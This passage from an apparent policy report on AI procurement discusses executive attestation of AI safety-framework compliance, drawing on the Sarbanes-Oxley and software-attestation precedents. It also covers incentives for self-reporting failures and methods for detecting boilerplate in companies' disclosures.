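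Requiring an executive to sign the adherence report might make them check all this before sending it. The federal government recently tried requiring signed statements for software security. A May 2021 executive order led to OMB memorandum M-22-18 in September 2022, which required agencies to get a signed statement from software producers before using their products. The White House approved a standard form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden Era Software Security Requirements*.

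The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, attested that the company consistently followed certain practices, including protecting the systems that build the software, tracking where components came from and checking for vulnerabilities. The signer also promised to tell agencies if the company stopped following them. A producer that couldn't attest to every practice could identify the gaps and submit a plan to close them, which is a useful precedent for an attestation with exceptions.

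On January 23, 2026, OMB withdrew the attestation requirement in memorandum M-26-05. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB's complaint about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". OMB also objected that the policy kept agencies from tailoring requirements to their own needs and ignored insecure hardware. The attestation had created some uncertainty for contractors, according to *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026).

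People disagree about how burdensome the form was. Writing for the industry body SAFECode, Lipner says in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the group did not find the form especially burdensome and was mainly concerned that it covered only some of the practices in NIST's guidance. The criticism that the form was unproven is harder to answer, because no public study appears to have tested whether it made software safer.

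Agencies can still use the software attestation form, as Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) explains, but companies may now face different demands from each agency. The attestation requirement had little legal protection. The administration had already dropped a directive to write it into the FAR, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

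OMB's complaint would apply equally to an AI attestation that executives could sign without looking at any evidence. It would be better for executives to sign the adherence report itself, which includes records and dates.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley certifications

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every quarterly and annual report. They must state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for internal controls and certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and certain kinds of fraud.

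Section 906 requires a separate statement that the report fully complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An executive who signs it knowing it is false can face a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the false certification is wilful, the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years.

The evidence that signatures changed reporting is mixed. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied a one-off order from the Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2002, which required executives of several hundred large companies to swear to their accounts. They found no detectable difference in how the market reacted to companies that certified and companies that did not. Investors may have already known which accounts to distrust, or may not have found a signature very informative. But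 Hirtle (2006) found that the share prices of large bank holding companies rose when their chief executives certified under the same order. This result may be more relevant to AI developers because they, like banks, are unusually hard for outsiders to assess.

Share prices only show what investors believed. Lobo and Zhou (2006) looked at companies' accounts and found that companies reported more cautiously after the act. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but relied more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending, to reach profit targets. Both studies compare the years before and after 2002, so they can't separate the effect of executives' signatures from the effects of Enron's recent collapse and the new audit regulator Congress created that year.

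Criminal penalties for false certification depend on proving what the signer knew. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive tried for false certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the company's accounting fraud.

Executive attestation may be more useful for its effect inside the company. Before signing the company's accounts, many executives now ask the managers below them to sign for their own parts. A safety attestation could work the same way, with the head of security signing for weight protection and the head of evaluations for the tests. It would have a weaker basis, though, because accounts follow detailed standards and are checked by an outside auditor, while each company writes its own safety framework.

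### Three ways to word the statement

| Wording | What the signer has to do | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| "We comply" | Guarantee the result, even if nobody has checked | Keep the commitments vague, or fix a lapse the day before signing, since the present tense covers only today |
| "To my knowledge after reasonable inquiry, we comply" | Investigate, then vouch for what they found | Ask few questions, or ask people who won't know the answers |
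| "We comply except as listed" | Produce a complete list of failures | Hide a serious failure among trivial ones, or describe it too vaguely to recognise |

Suppose an Anthropic executive had signed a statement in February 2026 that the company's biological filters covered all the traffic they were supposed to. "We comply" would have been false even if the executive believed it, and so would "We comply except as listed," because nobody knew to list the gap. The statement about knowledge could have been true, unless a reasonable inquiry would have included checking for traffic that bypassed the filters.

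Wording that limits an attestation to what the executive knows has a weakness, because companies can go a long time without noticing serious failures. According to a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office, one incident at Anthropic in April 2026 went undetected for about three months. The company started reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

But an absolute guarantee would punish honest executives for faults they couldn't have found, and could make them refuse to sign. The best choice combines the other two wordings and defines the inquiry:

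"Between March 1 and October 31, 2027, the Contractor met every commitment in framework version 4.1, except as listed in Schedule 1. I completed the inquiry in Schedule 2, and to my knowledge this statement is true."

Schedule 2 would require a signed confirmation from the person responsible for each commitment, a review of staff reports about noncompliance, and a search for systems or traffic that the safeguards miss. The signer would have to read any open findings from the outside reviewer. Schedule 1 would rank exceptions by seriousness, which would make it harder to hide the worst one.

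The chief executive should sign alongside the Chief Safety Officer, because the Chief Safety Officer may have approved some of the exceptions. This isn't a large change for Anthropic, whose chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer already approve each Risk Report. Both signatories should attest only to facts, such as whether a test took place. They should not have to attest that the overall risk is "low", which is a judgement that senior people at Anthropic disagreed about in August.

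Under the limit on certifications in 41 U.S.C. 1304, an agency can put this statement in a standard clause only if a statute specifically requires it or the agency head approves a written justification. The limit applies to procurement regulations, so it probably does not cover a term in a single solicitation, but the agency's lawyers should confirm that.

### Legal exposure and silence about failures

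Requiring an executive to sign adherence reports gives companies more reason to keep their frameworks vague, because the executive risks a penalty for a false statement, possibly including liability for false claims. Requiring minimum elements in a framework limits how vague a company can make it.

The bigger danger may be that companies don't disclose their failures. Much of what Anthropic disclosed in August was voluntary, and the disclosures drew critical headlines. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A contract that penalised every admitted failure would make the most candid company look like the worst supplier.

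To encourage candour, the contract can give credit for exceptions that the company reports itself. The size of the credit matters, as the invented contract shows. Each adherence report is worth $800,000. The outside firm tests 15 of the 48 noncritical controls, so it has about a 31% chance of selecting any one that the company failed to follow. If hiding the failure puts the whole $800,000 at risk, the expected cost of hiding it is:

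15/48 × $800,000 = $250,000

If admitting the failure costs $400,000, a company that cares only about money will stay silent. The deduction for a self-reported failure has to stay below $250,000, or the penalty for hiding one has to rise. The firm tests every critical control, so hiding a failure in one of them is much riskier.

Environmental enforcement offers some support for giving companies credit for self-reporting. The Environmental Protection Agency waives much of the penalty for companies that find a violation themselves, report it promptly and fix it. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. These companies chose to come forward, so the improvement may partly reflect that they were already more inclined to comply.

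The invented contract could waive the whole deduction if the company reports an exception within ten business days of finding it, before anyone else reports it, and completes the corrective steps on time. The contracting officer also wouldn't count the exception against the company's past performance. The company would lose both benefits if it had broken the commitment knowingly or repeated the same failure within a year. Even if the company kept them, the agency could still suspend a model that had become unsafe to use.

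## Preventing boilerplate

Crediting a company for admitting failures does little good if its descriptions of them could apply to any company. Companies have used such boilerplate in their annual reports for decades, and researchers have found ways to measure it.

### Three ways to measure it

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, studied the annual reports, known as 10-Ks, that US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Three of their measures would suit safety frameworks and adherence reports:

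| Sign of boilerplate | How the researchers count it | Invented example from a safety document |
|---|---|---|
| Text shared across companies | Words in sentences with a four-word phrase that at least 75% of companies used that year | "We are committed to the responsible development of AI." |
| Text repeated from year to year | Words in sentences with an eight-word phrase that the same company used the year before | An identical account of red-teaming in 2027 and 2028, although the company released three models in between |
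| Few names, numbers or dates | People, places, organisations, dollar amounts, percentages, dates and times per 1,000 words | "We regularly test our models with outside experts." |

With five leading developers, a phrase would have to appear in at least four frameworks to exceed the 75% threshold. Some phrases will exceed it only because every company is answering the same questions from SB 53.

The count of specifics is easy to inflate. "Since its founding in San Francisco in 2021, ExampleAI has taken safety seriously" contains a place, a date and a name, but no specifics about safety. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, tested a similar count against 94 ratings by accounting students and found a correlation of 0.51. The count is therefore good enough for deciding which documents to read first, but not for rejecting a document.

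### What happened to US annual reports

Dyer and colleagues analyzed 75,991 reports from 10,452 companies between 1996 and 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. Boilerplate and repeated text both tripled, so they grew faster than the reports did, while names, numbers and dates became scarcer. Over the whole period, about 29% of the words in a typical report were in boilerplate sentences, and about 67% were in sentences that reused a phrase from the previous year's report.

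Nearly all the extra length came from three of the 150 topics the researchers identified: fair-value accounting, internal controls and risk factors. New rules had required more disclosure on each. Many high-risk companies described their risks before the SEC began requiring a risk section in 2005. Low-risk companies added more text afterwards, and it was more generic.

The study doesn't test whether the extra text was useless, and standard wording can help a reader notice what is unusual. In *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, Gregory Miller (2017) warned against drawing strong conclusions from any one of the study's findings because its scope is so broad.

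Specific text seems to be more useful to investors. Hope and colleagues compared the risk sections of 14,865 reports with trading in each company's shares over the three days around filing. Share prices moved by an average of 4%, up or down. When a risk section was one standard deviation more specific, the price moved by a further 0.08 percentage points and trading volume was about 2% higher, which are small effects. Amounts of money and dates contributed the most, while the effect of names was not statistically significant.

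Drafters should be careful about applying this to AI, because the effect was significant only among companies that reported no research and development spending, and frontier developers spend heavily on it. Companies that spent more on research also wrote less specific risk sections, which the researchers attribute to fear of helping competitors.

Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) found in *Lazy Prices* that changes to the text of a company's financial reports predicted lower profits, bad news and even bankruptcy. In the working-paper version, they classify 86% of the changes as negative in tone. An investor who bought shares in companies that changed little and bet against those that changed a lot would have earned up to 7% a year more than standard risk models predict. For changes in the risk section alone, the figure was over 22%.

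One of their examples is Baxter, a medical products company. In its report for 2008, Baxter said "additional charges" related to its Colleague infusion pump were possible. In the next year's report, it changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price didn't react when Baxter filed that report in February 2010, but it fell by more than 20% about two months later, when newspapers reported tighter regulation of such pumps and a recall of Baxter's.

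Few investors seem to have compared a company's annual report with the previous year's. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that investors downloaded the average company's annual report from the SEC's website only about 28 times immediately after filing, though some may have read it elsewhere. Stock prices adjusted sooner when more of the people who downloaded a report also downloaded the previous year's.

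### AI risks, modern slavery and conflict minerals

Many companies have recently started writing about AI risk, and most of what they write is generic. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify passages in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies. The share of reports that mention AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. But only 4.3% of the 2025 reports counted as substantive, or about one in ten of those that mentioned AI risk.

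They rate passages as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" is boilerplate. A moderate passage names an area of risk, such as AI regulation, without explaining how it could cause harm or what the company is doing about it. In their example of a substantive passage, a company sets aside £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with the EU AI Act by a stated date.

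The 4.3% figure may be a little harsh. Jaworski and Sutton rate each report by its most common kind of passage, so a report with one excellent paragraph and four generic ones would count as boilerplate. They also warn that their finer classifications are noisier than the count of reports that mention AI risk.

US companies followed a similar pattern. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 10-Ks and found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. They then read the AI passages from 50 companies and found boilerplate in every group they examined, though they didn't measure how much. None of the passages discussed dangerous AI capabilities, even though the 50 companies included Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. A 10-K only has to cover risks that matter to the business or its investors,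 which may explain the omission and means that an agency can't rely on 10-Ks to learn about catastrophic risk.

The UK's Modern Slavery Act requires larger companies to publish a yearly statement on what they do about forced labour in their operations and supply chains. According to *AIMSCheck* (2025), about 12,000 statements are due each year, and anyone checking them has to separate evidence from jargon and vague assertions.

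Researchers who study such statements have written rules for doing this, which a contract reviewer could adapt. *AIMS.au* (2025), which deals with the equivalent Australian law, accepts a sentence that names cleaning, catering and security services as the riskier parts of a supply chain, but rejects one that says only that slavery could exist in the technology sector. Under the rules in *Judging by the Rules* (2025), a company that says its risk is low has to explain why and give the analysis behind the claim. A framework that says only "we consider the risk of model theft to be low" would fail the same test.

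In the early years of US conflict-minerals reporting, many companies reported that they could not determine which country their minerals came from. That may have been honest, but it meant a company could complete the report without supplying the main fact it was supposed to contain.

### Why repetitive reports can still be informative

The best evidence that mandatory risk disclosures aren't always boilerplate comes from *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2013), a study of 9,076 reports from the first four years in which the SEC required a risk section. Riskier companies wrote more about risk, and they gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced most. When a company wrote more about risk than expected, its share price tended to fall around the filing date and to be more volatile over the following year.

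This is compatible with the growth of boilerplate. Campbell and colleagues counted words about risk without judging the quality of each sentence. When a company suddenly adds three pages about lawsuits, investors learn something even if its lawyers copied every sentence from a template. New information can also appear in a small part of a repetitive document, as it did in Baxter's report. The previous year's text and the company's measurable characteristics explained about 80% of the variation in risk disclosures, and investors reacted to the rest. The researchers accept that critics may still be right to want more specific text.

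An investor can profit from knowing that risk sections are informative on average, because even weak information about each company is useful across thousands of them. That average is of little use to an agency, which is buying from one developer and needs to know, for example, whether the model's weights were secure on March 15.

### Why companies write boilerplate

The best-supported cause of boilerplate is that many rules reward companies for mentioning a subject, regardless of what they say about it. This would explain why low-risk companies responded to the SEC's requirement with so much generic text, and it is consistent with the gap between 41.2% and 4.3% in the UK reports. SB 53's list of subjects creates the same incentive.

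There is also fairly good evidence that reviewers usually accept poor work. The SEC sometimes objects to generic text, but most of it gets through. In one case where it did object, according to Hope and colleagues, a reviewer told Eagle Materials, a building-materials company, that a warning about its pension assets was "too broad and generic". Contracting officers have also accepted faulty subcontracting reports. This evidence does not show that rejecting poor work would make companies write better reports.

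Fear of liability can encourage both boilerplate and detail. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018) point out in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* that a risk section may count as "meaningful cautionary language" under US securities law and so protect a company's forecasts from lawsuits. This gives the company a reason to list every conceivable risk and never delete one. But leaving out detail can be costly. Campbell and colleagues recount that Credit Suisse paid $70 million in 2011 to settle a lawsuit in which investors had cited SEC criticism of its risk section.

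Companies also have commercial reasons to be vague. Besides protecting secrets, they may want to avoid alarming people. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures* reports experiments in which more specific text about a risk's causes made people more willing to invest, while more specific text about its consequences made them less willing. An AI developer might therefore explain in detail how someone could steal its model but say very little about what the thief could do with it.

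There is only weak evidence that advisers spread boilerplate by copying it between clients. Most of the federal contractors GAO interviewed about affirmative action plans used outside lawyers or consultants, which makes copying plausible. In Dyer and colleagues' 10-K data, clients of the largest audit firms had about 2% more boilerplate words than similar companies, but their reports were also about 5% longer, so the share of boilerplate was no higher.

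### Matching remedies to causes

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Possible contract term | Evidence that it would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required figures | Fear of liability; rules that reward mention | Each test entry gives the date, the number of participants, the result and its range | Moderate for investors, but unclear for companies with large research budgets |
| Model-specific statements | Copying by advisers | Each claim about risk names the model, its version and the supporting record | Weak, with no direct test |
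| Marked-up comparison | No reader who rejects poor work | The company marks every change since its last report | Fairly good evidence that readers miss less; none that companies write better |
| Rejection of generic text | No reader who rejects poor work | The officer may reject a statement that would be just as true of another developer's model | Weak, though people can apply such rules |
| Page limits | Rules that reward mention | At most 25 pages of narrative, with no limit on records | Very weak |
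| Yearly revision of the minimum elements | Rules that reward mention | GSA rewrites or drops elements that draw the same answer from every company | Indirect, from the growth of 10-Ks |

Required figures are the best place to start because the reviewer can also check them. They reduce the influence of liability only if a company can't use a general warning as an excuse, so the contract should add: "A general statement of risk does not excuse a failure to meet a commitment." Companies worried about secrecy can put the figures in the confidential annex.

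A reviewer can test whether a statement is specific to a model by replacing the model's name with a competitor's and asking whether the statement would still be true. "We tested Model A thoroughly for biological risk" probably would be, but "The 60 novices using Model A succeeded 1.4 times as often as those with only the internet" almost certainly would not. The reviewer should apply this test to descriptions of tests, risks and failures, but not to commitments, because two companies can honestly make the same promise, such as reporting incidents within 72 hours.

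The government's right to reject text matters more than its guidance on how to write it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that companies wrote more about cybersecurity after the SEC issued guidance, but researchers still disagree about whether the quality improved. When the government rejects text, it should quote the generic sentence and state what is missing.

Page limits are popular but could do harm, because a company that has to cut ten pages may drop the awkward details first. The SEC has tried a softer approach, requiring companies to add a summary of up to two pages if their risk section runs to more than 15. The American Accounting Association's *Do Risk Summaries Actually Help Investors Understand Financial Risks?* describes a study that compares this summary with links between each risk and the related line in the accounts. An adherence report could link each entry to its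 evidence in the same way.

GSA should revise the minimum elements regularly because companies learn which answers pass. If every developer answers the question about searching for new risks with "we hold a review every six months", GSA could use the next solicitation to ask which risks the latest review found and what the company did about each one. GSA should also remove elements that no longer produce useful information, since companies rarely delete old text on their own. If an element doesn't apply to a company, a one-sentence explanation of why is better than two pages of filler.

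### A similarity check

A reviewer can use a simple calculation, the Jaccard similarity, to help decide where to look. It divides the number of distinct words two documents share by the number that appear in either. Cohen and colleagues, who use it as one of four measures, apply it to words, but it works for phrases too.

Suppose the supplier in the invented contract wins a renewal and submits an adherence report in November 2027 and another in November 2028. Each contains 100 distinct phrases, and 90 of them appear in both. The two reports contain 100 + 100 − 90 = 110 distinct phrases between them, so the overlap is:

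90 / 110 ≈ 0.82

This is high enough to prompt questions. If the company released two models and replaced its head of security during the year, the reviewer might ask why so little of the report changed. The reviewer might also ask for the dates of the latest tests, or compare the section on weight security with the outside assessor's findings.

But the figure doesn't prove neglect. The contract requires the company to copy each commitment word for word, which guarantees some repetition. The reviewer should first remove the shared phrases that come from those commitments. If there are 60, that leaves 30 shared phrases out of 50, an overlap of 0.60. Some of those 30 may describe a security system that hasn't changed and still works. In the 10-K research, companies that kept their text the same did better than those that changed it.

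A high overlap can also hide an important change. Two versions of a framework might have 100 phrases each and differ only in that "will notify" has become "may notify". They would share 99 of 101 distinct phrases, an overlap of 0.98, even though the company had dropped a binding promise. The reviewer would catch this only by reading the marked-up text.

AI-written text makes the check much easier to defeat. A company could ask a model to reword last year's report without adding any facts. If only 5 of the 40 phrases outside the copied commitments remained, the overlap in that part would fall from 0.60 to 5/75, or about 0.07. The report would look new even though nobody had re-examined the evidence. A model can also add dates and numbers that make vague text look specific. Jaworski and Sutton cite a similar concern that generative AI makes the text of company reports less reliable as evidence.

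The reviewer should pick several specific statements from each report and check them against the records. Banning AI drafting would be pointless, because AI developers use their own products and an agency couldn't enforce the ban.

Reviewers can also use AI, especially to find the passages worth reading. The classifier that Jaworski and Sutton used found 97% of the passages that their human-checked labels marked as AI risk, and 82% of its flags were correct. It matched those labels much less often on the kind of risk a passage described, so a person should decide whether to reject a report.
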